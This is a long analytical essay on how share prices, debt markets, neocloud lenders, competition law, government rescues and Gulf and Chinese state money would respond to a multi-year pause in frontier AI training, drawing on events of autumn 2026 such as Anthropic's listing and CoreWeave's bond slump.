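Investors had other worries that day. After a drone attack led Saudi Arabia to close a pipeline, Brent crude approached $110 a barrel in the morning before settling at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time since 2023, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). Traders also put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at nearly 90%.

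These pressures could explain why the whole market fell slightly, but they don't explain well the gap of more than nine percentage points between chipmakers and software companies. Both groups depend heavily on distant profits, so higher rates should hurt both. The bond yield also ended the day a little lower than it began, while the chip shares did not recover. The essay and the endorsements that followed it are therefore the most likely cause of the gap.

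The size of the falls is much harder to interpret. A share price moves by the loss investors expect from a pause multiplied by the change in how likely they think a pause is, and nobody knows how much that likelihood changed. Nvidia fell by a little over 3%. If investors had come to think a pause was five percentage points more likely, that fall would imply that they expected a pause to cut Nvidia's value by about two-thirds. If they had come to think it was 20 points more likely, the implied loss would be about 17%.

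The change in probability was likely small. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the laboratories had announced no moratorium on training: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." He thinks either everyone agrees to slow down or everyone races ahead. If most investors agreed with him, prices moved on 14 September in response to talk, and a signed agreement could move them many times further.

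The losses did not last. A week later the Nasdaq closed at a record, with chip shares leading the rise, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). Falling oil prices and bond yields helped. By 28 September, bond yields were at their highest in nearly two decades, but the Nasdaq was still 2.4% and the S&P 500 0.8% above their closes on the day of the sell-off, according to figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026).

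### Why companies that buy chips might gain

Luria attributed the split between chipmakers and their customers to who pays for data centres. Nvidia earns money when other companies build them, and the neocloud CoreWeave depends on the same boom. Microsoft, Amazon and Google pay for the construction. They have to keep building while AI improves quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop adding capacity, go on renting out what they have, and keep the money they would have spent. He compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it was still using its existing ones.

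Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, mostly on AI data centres (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*). A hypothetical hyperscaler that collects $200 billion a year from its business and spends $190 billion on construction has $10 billion left over. If it halved construction, it would have $105 billion left over even if its sales didn't grow, but its suppliers would lose $95 billion of orders.

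A pause would also reduce the hyperscalers' dependence on outside investors, which is currently a weakness. They paid for the first years of the AI boom with their own cash, but Veiga reports that they increasingly raise money from the markets. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and in June Alphabet said it was raising $80 billion by selling shares. Companies that stopped building could stop raising money on this scale, though they would still have to pay for buildings and chips already on order.

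Luria's account does not fit all of the day's prices. Amazon is among the largest builders of data centres, so it should have risen with Alphabet and Microsoft, but it was falling in the morning. Most software companies have little data-centre construction to cut, yet software was one of the day's best-performing groups.

The technology analyst Dan Ives offered a different explanation, which better fits the rise in software shares. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, software companies, Meta and other model developers could catch up. On this view, the gains came at the expense of the leading labs, neither of which was publicly traded in September. Ives also pointed out that China was not slowing down, and that the Chinese lab Z.ai had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

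The hyperscalers would also have losses in a pause. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion, and whether they receive it depends on Anthropic's finances. Hyperscalers' share prices also depend on growth. On 29 October, Alphabet's main class of shares fell 12.6%, its worst day ever, after the company reported weaker growth than analysts had expected and more than $51 billion of spending on property and equipment in one quarter (AP's *A historic drop for Alphabet’s stock drags the US market lower*). In a pause, investors would welcome lower spending, but their concern about a slowdown in sales might outweigh that.

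### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

Nvidia's shares had fallen far more on 27 January 2025, by about 17%, after DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and had apparently cost much less to train. Investors feared that laboratories would need fewer chips. Nvidia lost more than $590 billion of market value, still the largest one-day loss on record when Alphabet's shares fell in October 2026, according to The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026).

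That fall was about five times as large in percentage terms as the one on 14 September. The ratio is a poor measure of how investors' fear of cheap Chinese models compares with their fear of a pause, because anyone could already download and test DeepSeek's model, whereas the pause was a proposal that the US government opposed.

The earlier episode suggests that a sudden fall in a company's share price is a poor guide to its sales over the following year. After investors panicked about demand for Nvidia's chips, its revenue rose 65%, from $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025 to $215.9 billion in the next, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. But a pause could cut demand more directly than an efficient model, because it would forbid some of the work that the chips do.

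### Anthropic's listing

When Anthropic listed in November, two months after its chief executive called for slower progress, investor demand was strong enough for the company to raise both the price and the number of shares. It had marketed the shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83, according to Ali (2026), in *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session*. They closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, even though worries about AI pushed the main US indexes to seven-month lows that day, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

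The buyers were investing in a company that had not committed to slowing down alone. In September, the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking on its own was letting in outside evaluators. He left the pace of development to democratic governments and the industry together. If every company slows down, Anthropic keeps its position, and by the reasoning above it might even spend less to hold it. Investors could buy the shares whether they found a joint slowdown acceptable or thought it would never happen.

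On the day of the listing, Amodei went further, saying that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment for as long as safety required and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic had set the listing price the day before, so his statement could not have affected it.

The shares then fell sharply. On 24 November they closed at $81.91, below the offer price for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* gives several explanations, including higher interest rates, competition from free downloadable models, and an offering that was too big and too expensive. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the company had simply "raised too much money". Turmoil at Nvidia, where Jensen Huang had lost his job as chief executive and then got it back, made things worse. None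 of the analysts quoted in the article blamed Amodei's calls for restraint.

Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, did tell The Straits Times that if companies built fewer data centres, Anthropic would develop more slowly, reducing its future revenue and therefore its valuation. This is the same effect as the markdown of G. But her forecast concerns a slowdown in construction, which could leave Anthropic short of capacity even without a ban on training.

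### The day Anthropic announced a delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day it announced the delay to pretraining, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The Nasdaq rose only 1.45% that day and the S&P 500 0.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

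Other news that day probably did more than the pause to raise the price. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought them overblown. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed the rise largely to excitement about the rumours and to a Reuters report that an announcement about encryption was coming. The shares also joined the MSCI global indexes at the close, which obliges funds that track those indexes to buy them, and there was speculation that November's sales had beaten expectations, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site. The shares had already risen about 11%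 on the previous trading day.

Even without these complications, a six-week delay was too short to test the formula, under which it would lower Anthropic's value by roughly 1%. Single-day price moves of 6%, 11% and 16% within one week could completely hide an effect of that size. The rise does count against one version of the claim, in which investors sell as soon as a laboratory says it has stopped training, because Anthropic's shareholders could have sold then and did not.

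The shares have continued to rise. On 1 December an analyst at the investment bank Baird recommended buying them and called sentiment about AI "too bearish" (MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising*, 2026). On 3 December the shares reached a record $122.18 during the day (CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*) and closed at $121.04, 46% above the offer price (finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?*, 2026). That close was 64% above the low of 25 November, eight days earlier. No plausible change in the outlook for a pause could justify such a swing, so the share price is a very noisy measure of what investors think about a pause.

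### OpenAI's smaller round

OpenAI's fundraising is less encouraging. Mint reported that around the end of September the company was seeking at least $30 billion in private money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The November figures were $11 billion, a little over a third of that amount, and a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 11% lower.

The formula gives an 11% cut for a one-year delay at a company whose whole value lies in future models. OpenAI had interrupted its training over the summer, and Altman had said he would not list the company until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models. Investors may well have offered a lower price because of the longer wait. But AI shares in general had fallen by November, and the $11 billion may be the first instalment of a larger sum. Some investors may also have kept their money for Anthropic's listing, which was days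 away. Altman maintained that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though he was not a neutral judge.

### What capital flight would look like

Falling share prices are not capital flight, because another investor buys every share that is sold. Ali cites figures showing that on each of two days in Anthropic's first week of trading, while the price was falling, individual investors bought about $100 million more of its shares than they sold.

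The figure that matters to the companies is net funding, which is the money they raise by selling shares and borrowing, minus what they pay out in loan repayments, dividends and share buybacks. Capital flight would show up as several quarters in which net funding was negative and companies that wanted money could not get it. The second condition is essential in a pause because hyperscalers that stopped building would need to raise less, so net funding could turn negative even if every company in the sector were in good health. Cancelled share sales, offerings priced below their advertised range and lenders refusing to renew loans would be much better evidence than negative net funding alone.

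By this standard, there was no general capital flight from US AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in a falling market, at a price above its range. On the day of the September sell-off, reports appeared that Nvidia was discussing investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Lenders did become more cautious about data centres, which endangers neoclouds more than Anthropic.

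Investment from suppliers would be less dependable in a pause. Chip and cloud companies provided about a quarter of the $107 billion that Anthropic initially raised in November, by buying shares privately. Chipmakers would be among the first to lose sales if training stopped, so they might have less to invest in a laboratory that needed help, although they would also have a strong motive to keep a large customer in business.

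### Where the money might go

Investors who left AI shares this autumn seem to have kept most of their money in the United States. On 22 October, Nvidia fell 4.4% and CoreWeave 10.1%, but most US shares rose, and yields on US government bonds fell sharply, as happens when investors buy the bonds (Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026)). When Alphabet had its record fall a week later, four out of five companies in the S&P 500 gained, including the drugmaker Eli Lilly, which rose 6.6%. These price movements show what investors preferred, not how much money they moved. In mid-November the decline spread to the wider market, so other US shares don't always hold up when AI shares fall.

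Government bonds are an unusually attractive alternative at the moment. A ten-year US bond paid about 5% a year for much of the autumn, with almost no risk of default. An investor who expects a two-year pause could move money into bonds and return when training resumed. The labs would lose that funding, but it would stay in American hands and could come back quickly, so the shift would hurt the US in its competition with China much less than if the money went to a Chinese competitor.

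Investors might also move into bonds for reasons other than a pause. The research firm Capital Economics expects the AI bubble to burst in 2027 and take the S&P 500 down by more than 20%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. If a pause began in the same year, people would probably blame it for losses that were coming anyway.

For China to gain directly, investors would have to buy shares in Chinese AI companies, many of which they can buy through Hong Kong. The evidence that they would do so is weak. Hong Kong's Hang Seng index rose 0.5% on 14 September, when AI shares elsewhere were falling, but the index includes banks, insurers and property companies as well as technology firms. On 22 October it fell 3%, more than the Nasdaq. In that sell-off, investors treated Chinese and US technology shares as the same risky bet. They would have even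 less reason to switch in an agreed pause, because Chinese laboratories could not train better models either. A pause that bound only US companies would make switching far more attractive.

### Limits on moving money between the two countries

US law would block some of this money. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI or chips. As first issued, the rule mainly restricts private deals, such as a venture-capital fund buying part of a start-up, and exempts ordinary purchases of publicly traded shares, including those listed in Hong Kong. An American pension fund could therefore have to wait until a Chinese laboratory listed before investing in it. The US government also forbids Americans to own shares in some companies that it links to the Chinese military, and it could add AI companies to that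 list if Americans began moving money into them during a pause.

China's limits mainly restrict money leaving the country. An individual can ordinarily change the equivalent of $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and most purchases of foreign shares must go through official channels with quotas. If Chinese savers lost faith in AI, most of their money would therefore have to stay in China. The government could then try to steer it back to the AI labs through state banks and funds, which the US government largely cannot do. But savers could also leave the money in bank deposits or buy government bonds, as Americans would.

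Hong Kong does not have these controls, so foreign investors can sell and take their money out whenever they like. A Chinese lab that raises money there depends on investors who can leave as easily as Anthropic's can.

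## Which US companies would fail, and who would buy or rescue them?

Neoclouds would probably fail before the leading laboratories, because they rely on new loans to repay old ones and may need to borrow again within months. A laboratory with a large bank balance can wait years for investors to regain confidence.

### From a deferred order to a default

If a laboratory responds to a pause by deferring its expansion, it keeps paying for the computing contracts it cannot cancel, but lets an expiring one lapse and shelves a plan to rent more. The neocloud that rents it chips has already borrowed to buy more of them. The neocloud would normally repay a loan that falls due by taking out a new one, but lenders now refuse because they expect less rent and a lower resale price for the chips pledged as security. Once the neocloud misses that payment, its other lenders can usually demand their money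 too. If they seize and sell the chips, chip prices fall further and the next neocloud finds it harder to borrow.

A hypothetical example shows why a neocloud can fail before a laboratory that rents its computers. The neocloud has $1 billion in cash and $8 billion of debt at 10% interest, with $3 billion of that debt due this year. It collects $4 billion a year in rent and spends $1 billion on electricity and other running costs. One laboratory pays $1 billion of the rent under a contract that is about to expire.

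| Next 12 months (invented figures, $ billion) | Laboratory renews | Laboratory leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rent | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Running costs and interest | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Debt falling due | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Cash at the end | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The laboratory has $20 billion in the bank and was losing $4 billion a year. By leaving, it cuts its annual loss to $3 billion, so its cash lasts nearly seven years instead of five. Its departure also leaves the neocloud $0.8 billion short within a year.

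Whether lenders would cover that gap depends on how much the chips would sell for. Suppose lenders will allow total debt of up to 80% of that value. After putting all its spare cash into repayments, the neocloud still owes $5.8 billion. If its chips are worth $10 billion, the limit is $8 billion and it can easily borrow the missing $0.8 billion. If chip prices have fallen by 40%, the chips are worth $6 billion and the limit is $4.8 billion, which is $1 billion less than the neocloud already owes.

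Chip values have moved by this much before. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis figures showing that the short-term rent for an H100, the Nvidia chip that most laboratories wanted in 2023, fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. Rents then recovered. In August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that even its older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, 2026). A pause would push rents down by leaving training chips idle, but it would also push them up, because companies would build fewer data centres and old chips would face less competition from new ones.

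### How close CoreWeave is to the edge

Long contracts should slow this chain of events at CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud. CoreWeave (2026) reported that customers had committed to pay it about $132.5 billion as of the end of September. Meta accounts for up to $35 billion of its contracts and OpenAI for about $22 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* A training pause would not release customers from take-or-pay contracts. But CoreWeave receives the money only if it delivers the computing capacity, and it is running about 1.7 of the 4.6 gigawatts of power it has contracted for. If lenders stopped paying for construction, CoreWeave would lose the part of the $132.5 billion that depends on unbuilt sites.

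CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its third-quarter interest bill was $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million. *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile commentary whose main figures match the company's own, reports a further $18.7 billion of lease liabilities. It also reports that $10.6 billion of the debt is due within a year and that CoreWeave has $4.1 billion of freely available cash.

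In the third quarter, CoreWeave's business brought in $1.98 billion of cash after interest, and it spent $9.44 billion on property and equipment. If it stopped buying equipment and its customers kept paying, it would collect about $7.9 billion over a year. Added to the $4.1 billion in hand, that makes $12 billion, just enough to repay the $10.6 billion. A fall of about 18% in its cash income would use up the margin. This rough estimate leaves out payments for chips CoreWeave has already ordered, which would worsen its position. It also leaves out the revenue that new capacity is quickly adding and the roughly $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits CoreWeave expects by early 2027, which would improve it.

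CoreWeave also cannot move its cash around freely. Cape Fear Advisors read seven of its loan agreements for *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026) and found that the income from each customer contract first repays the loan for that contract. The parent company has to find the money for its own bonds, supplier credit, and its share of each project's cost. Extrapolating from the third quarter, Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43–62% of the principal due in 2027 falls outside the contract loans. CoreWeave could therefore default on a bond even if its contract with Meta is sound.

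Nvidia has agreed that through April 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. The agreement is valuable protection if CoreWeave loses one customer, but it is less dependable in a pause, when Nvidia's own sales would fall and other neoclouds would also want help.

### Special-purpose vehicles and the lenders behind them

Special-purpose vehicles owe much of the debt for AI chips. These are separate companies that borrow money, buy the equipment and lease it to an AI company. In October 2026 Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a $63 billion vehicle that will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. According to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026), about $43.5 billion of this is senior debt, which the vehicle must repay first. Broadcom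 guarantees the value of the equipment up to the amount of the senior debt. Blackstone is the only lender committed so far to the next layer of debt, which takes losses before the senior debt does.

If Anthropic stopped paying while the vehicle still owed all its senior debt, and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would have to make up as much as $23.5 billion. The junior lenders would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom had already promised up to $29 billion of support in an earlier $35 billion deal for Anthropic, so its two guarantees could total about $72 billion. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but it warned that several such deals in a short time would increase the risk.

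Anthropic would still owe the lease payments during a pause and could afford them for several years, so a pause would not directly trigger these losses. This vehicle's lenders are therefore safer than its size suggests, at least until Anthropic runs low on money.

Other financing vehicles let the tenant leave the lease early. Meta's joint venture for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana, issued $27 billion of bonds, and the fund manager Blue Owl put in about $3 billion. Meta can leave its lease every four years, but must then make up any shortfall when Blue Owl sells the site, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. Meta therefore bears much of the risk, even though the debt is on the joint venture's balance sheet. If the site sold for $15 billion while investors were still owed the full $30 billion, Meta would pay about $15 billion plus a modest profit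 for Blue Owl.

Oracle, an old software company that now builds data centres for OpenAI and others, is more exposed than the largest cloud companies. The price of insuring its debt against default reached a record in mid-October of nearly 2.9% of the debt per year, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). Such prices imply a chance of default. If insurance costs a share s of the debt each year, and lenders expect to recover a share R after a default, the chance of a default within five years is roughly:

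**1 − e^(−5s/(1−R))**

Assuming, as is usual, that lenders recover 40% of what they are owed, Oracle's price implies about a 21% chance of default. SoftBank's price of 4.24% implies 30%, and CoreWeave's October peak of 11.9% implies 63%. The true chances are probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

A growing share of the money comes from private credit, loans made by investment funds instead of banks. Blackstone, Carlyle and BlackRock have all taken part in loans to CoreWeave. Carlyle estimated in October that private credit might have to finance about $1 trillion of AI computing, more than half of what private credit funds now manage, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. According to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*, Moody's expects many private loans to fall due between 2027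 and 2029, when weaker borrowers may struggle to replace them. A long pause starting in 2027 would overlap with those years. Moody's also worries that trouble at one chipmaker, cloud company or laboratory could weaken the others, because they invest in, lend to and buy from one another.

In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that increased borrowing by AI companies could turn a fall in their share prices into losses for lenders. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. Both institutions were considering a market correction in which companies could still train new models.

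### The slump of October and November 2026

Borrowing became much more expensive for neoclouds in the autumn of 2026, although no pause was in prospect. The Nasdaq closed at a record on 6 October. By 30 October the Nasdaq 100 had fallen about 10%, according to the newsletter AI Central. CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 15% on 14 October, and the next day the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). The bonds originally paid 9.75%. At that yield, borrowing another $5 billion without security would have cost CoreWeave about $800 million a year in interest, more than it earned from operations in the first nine months of 2026.

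The data-centre operator Switch, the neocloud Nscale and SoftBank-backed SB Energy postponed their stock-market listings, and AirTrunk and Firmus pulled or paused theirs, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026). Nscale had wanted a valuation of $30 billion, but a group of investors suggested $16–19 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*. Another neocloud, Nebius, took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the market in riskier bonds to reopen, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Nebius would have to find new money within a year of taking that loan, even if training had paused by then.

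Reuters attributes the postponed listings partly to higher interest rates. Higher rates explain less of the fall in CoreWeave's bonds, because ten-year government bond yields barely changed that week. Lenders were questioning whether neoclouds could carry so much debt. On 14 October the research firm Gartner added to their doubts by predicting that more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently.

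Weak demand was not the cause either. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter*. Its revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier. If lenders will shut out a company growing this fast, they would probably be far harsher on one whose customers had just stopped training.

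But they kept lending against good security. In November CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured borrowing by the parent company at current yields and planned a loan secured on customer contracts, at an expected 7–7.5% interest. Its shares rose 25% on 11 November, the day after it published its results, according to Mint's *Why this American stock skyrocketed 25% but plunged 6% later*. Lenders also had money available. Funds that lend directly to companies raised $129 billion in the first nine months of the year, 35% more than a year earlier, although their lending fell 28% in the third quarter.

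CoreWeave's recovery is poor evidence of how it would fare in a pause, because it won investors back with faster growth and higher forecasts, and in a pause it might have neither. The slump does give some idea of how quickly things can go wrong, since the market for a neocloud's unsecured debt effectively closed within about two weeks.

OpenAI's fundraising shrank in the same weeks. At the end of October it cut its target by a third, to roughly $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report that AI Central cites. But OpenAI could wait to raise money, unlike a neocloud with a bond falling due.

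### Who could last longest

The table ranks the main groups by how long they could last in a multi-year training pause. The order is a judgement, least certain for the two middle groups.

| Group | What would keep it going | What could bring it down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hyperscalers | Profits from other businesses; freedom to build less | Orders already placed; guarantees to lenders |
| 2. Anthropic and OpenAI | Cash raised in 2026; revenue from existing models | Fixed computing bills |
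| 3. Smaller laboratories | Few staff and smaller commitments | Little revenue; dependence on new investors |
| 4. Neoclouds | Long contracts with large customers | Debt that falls due during the pause |

Alphabet is the most profitable of these companies and belongs at the top of the ranking, even though its free cash flow was negative in the second quarter of 2026, according to Exame (2026). Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's business after it has paid for buildings and equipment. Alphabet planned to spend $195–205 billion on these in 2026, or about $50 billion a quarter, so cutting that by 25% would save it about $12.5 billion every three months. CoreWeave could also stop building, but lenders already have a claim on most of the cash it would save.

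Alphabet could not cut its spending immediately, since it has already ordered chips and signed building contracts. A later pause may leave all the hyperscalers worse off. Moody's expects the five largest and CoreWeave to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027, partly with borrowed money. Even so, they would have something to sell whichever laboratory survived. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud* points out that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can profit whether a business uses Claude, an old version of ChatGPT or a cheap Chinese model.

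Oracle is more at risk than the other large cloud companies because it relies more on debt and on OpenAI. SpaceXAI's risk is harder to judge because its parent has income from rockets and satellite internet, but Elon Musk says it has borrowed $40 billion for chips.

How long OpenAI could last depends on how much money it has left, which it has not made public. Exame reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, believes the company has cash to spare after a $122 billion funding round earlier this year. If most of that money is still in the bank, OpenAI could probably last about as long as Anthropic could have before its listing. If OpenAI has already spent much of it on computing, it would run out sooner.

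Smaller laboratories vary even more in how long they could survive a pause. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, planned to sell nothing until it had built an AI far more capable than people. A long training pause would stop it from building its only planned product. But by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had only a few dozen employees, so it could pay them for many years if it cut its spending on computing. A laboratory with the same $3 billion but 500 staff and large chip rentals would run short of money much sooner.

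The research firm Morningstar thinks the neocloud Nebius has a stronger balance sheet than its rivals CoreWeave and IREN, because it has raised money by selling shares and convertible notes and has little net debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Fall Premarket*.

### Who would buy the failures

Industry executives expect only seven to ten of the hundreds of neoclouds to survive, according to The Information. Feeley expects the buyers to be companies that own power supplies and have investment-grade credit ratings. He thinks sites already connected to electricity would be the most valuable assets, and that buyers would treat the chips as inventory that loses value every month.

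Bankruptcy would usually change who owned a data centre without shutting it down. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating while a court stops creditors from seizing its property. It can also sell its data centres to the highest bidder, often free of the old debts. If a hyperscaler paid $4 billion for a site that had cost $10 billion, the lenders would lose heavily. But the site would still run the same number of chips, and the new owner could rent them out for less.

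In a pause, a buyer might take a neocloud's finished sites and abandon the unfinished ones. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said in October that investors preferred projects close to completion and wanted higher returns from the rest. More than 60% of the power CoreWeave has contracted for is not yet in use. The United States would therefore lose some future capacity through consolidation, but little of what it has today. US export controls would also make it hard for a Chinese company to buy the most advanced chips from a bankrupt neocloud and ship them to China.

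A buyer that wanted a laboratory's researchers could hire them without buying the company. Microsoft did this in 2024, when it recruited most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Such a deal would be quick and would keep the team together, but it could leave the laboratory's creditors with claims on a company that had little of value left.

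Investors could also exchange what a laboratory owes them for a larger stake. If Anthropic missed its revenue targets, Broadcom could do this with the notes it had accepted in place of rent. Converting the full $42 billion at the agreed discount would give Broadcom about 3% of Anthropic if the company was still worth $1.5 trillion, or about 14% if its value had fallen to $300 billion. Neither stake would give Broadcom control, because Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of stockholders' votes, as AI Central reports. Nobody could buy the whole company without the co-founders' agreement unless it went bankrupt.

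### What competition law would allow

Competition law would probably be a bigger obstacle to buying a large lab than to buying a neocloud. US law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, regulators presume harm if the merged company would have more than 30% of a market and the merger would raise the concentration index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares, by more than 100 points. If a hyperscaler with 20% of the market for AI models bought a lab with 25%, they would have a combined 45% and the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 25 = 1,000 points.

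A buyer can still argue that the company it wants to buy would otherwise go out of business. To succeed, it must show that the company cannot pay its debts, could not recover through bankruptcy, and has looked for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. Anthropic could pay its debts for years, so it would not meet the first condition until then. An insolvent neocloud might meet it immediately. There are also hundreds of neoclouds, so the sale of a small one would hardly affect competition.

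Regulators are less likely to block a company from hiring a rival's team than from buying the rival, but merger law can still apply. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, and then cleared it. In an emergency, regulators might prefer a quick sale to a long review that left customers without service. But if three or four companies ended up controlling most US computing, they could charge new laboratories very high prices when training resumed.

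### Would Washington step in?

The US government has bought into a technology company it considers strategically important before. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion of federal money, most of which it had already promised Intel as grants. CoreWeave's debt due within a year is only slightly larger than that. But the Intel money came from programmes that Congress had approved, and rescuing neoclouds would probably need new authority from Congress.

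Loan guarantees would require less money at the start. If the government guaranteed $50 billion of loans, borrowers defaulted on a fifth of that amount and lenders recovered 40% of the defaulted debt, taxpayers would lose $6 billion. The government could charge fees to cover part of this loss. A guarantee would suit a company that had reliable customers but could not renew a loan during a panic. If the company's customers had left for good, a guarantee would only delay its failure.

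The US government could also buy computing for scientific research or for testing AI systems, using chips that a pause had left idle. It would have to buy far more than it has so far. The Pentagon's four contracts with AI companies in 2025 were worth up to $800 million in total, about 1% of what Anthropic alone owes for computing over the next 12 months.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout, because if one leading company failed, others would take its place. He was responding to Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, who had suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for loans to buy chips and soon withdrew the remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

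Sacks's argument is strong when one company fails because it managed its money badly, but weaker if a government-ordered pause hurts all of them at once. The government would then have caused some of the losses, and companies could reasonably ask for compensation. Officials' worries about China would also give them a reason to step in that they would not have if a restaurant chain went bankrupt.

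The case against a general rescue is still stronger, because most of the capacity would survive under new owners. A bailout of neoclouds would mainly protect shareholders and lenders who had accepted high returns for taking this risk, and it would encourage future companies to borrow too much. Voters might also object. In November the industry won only one of 45 local votes on data centres, according to Freedom Bunker. Narrower help, such as short-term guarantees for nearly finished sites, would be easier to defend than a promise to save any company.

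### Money from the Gulf states

Foreign governments might buy or rescue failing US companies before the US government did. MGX, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. It was also a founding investor in Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In October 2025 MGX joined BlackRock, Nvidia and others in agreeing to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic.

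Foreign states direct some of the financing of US AI companies through investors such as Gulf funds. These funds want profits, but they also want to build AI industries at home, so they might buy when ordinary shareholders were selling. A fund that already owned part of a laboratory would also want to protect its stake.

Gulf governments might not be able to rescue US companies. High oil prices give them more to invest only if they can export their oil, and September's attack on the Saudi pipeline showed that they may not be able to. The US government can also block a foreign purchase on security grounds. Gulf governments would probably ask for something in return, such as more chips for data centres in their own countries. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which is more than all the power CoreWeave has contracted.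 If Gulf governments saved American companies in exchange for more projects like this, US owners might keep their businesses while more of the computing capacity moved abroad.

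## How much of Chinese AI does the state pay for?

State funds can keep a Chinese laboratory going through a pause only if the money reaches it. Chinese governments invest heavily in technology, but much of the money goes to chipmakers, factories and young start-ups. DeepSeek, whose fundraising the press has covered in the most detail, raised about 156.5 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. State-owned investors reportedly supplied 19% of it, and the rest came from the company's founder, other Chinese companies and investment funds.

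### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund starts with money from a public budget and uses it mainly to buy shares in companies. The State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025), the central government's main instructions on these funds, allows governments at every level to set them up, alone or with "social capital". According to a translator's note, social capital means any money from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned companies and state banks. A fund with 1 billion yuan from a city and 2 billion from outside investors may therefore contain no private money.

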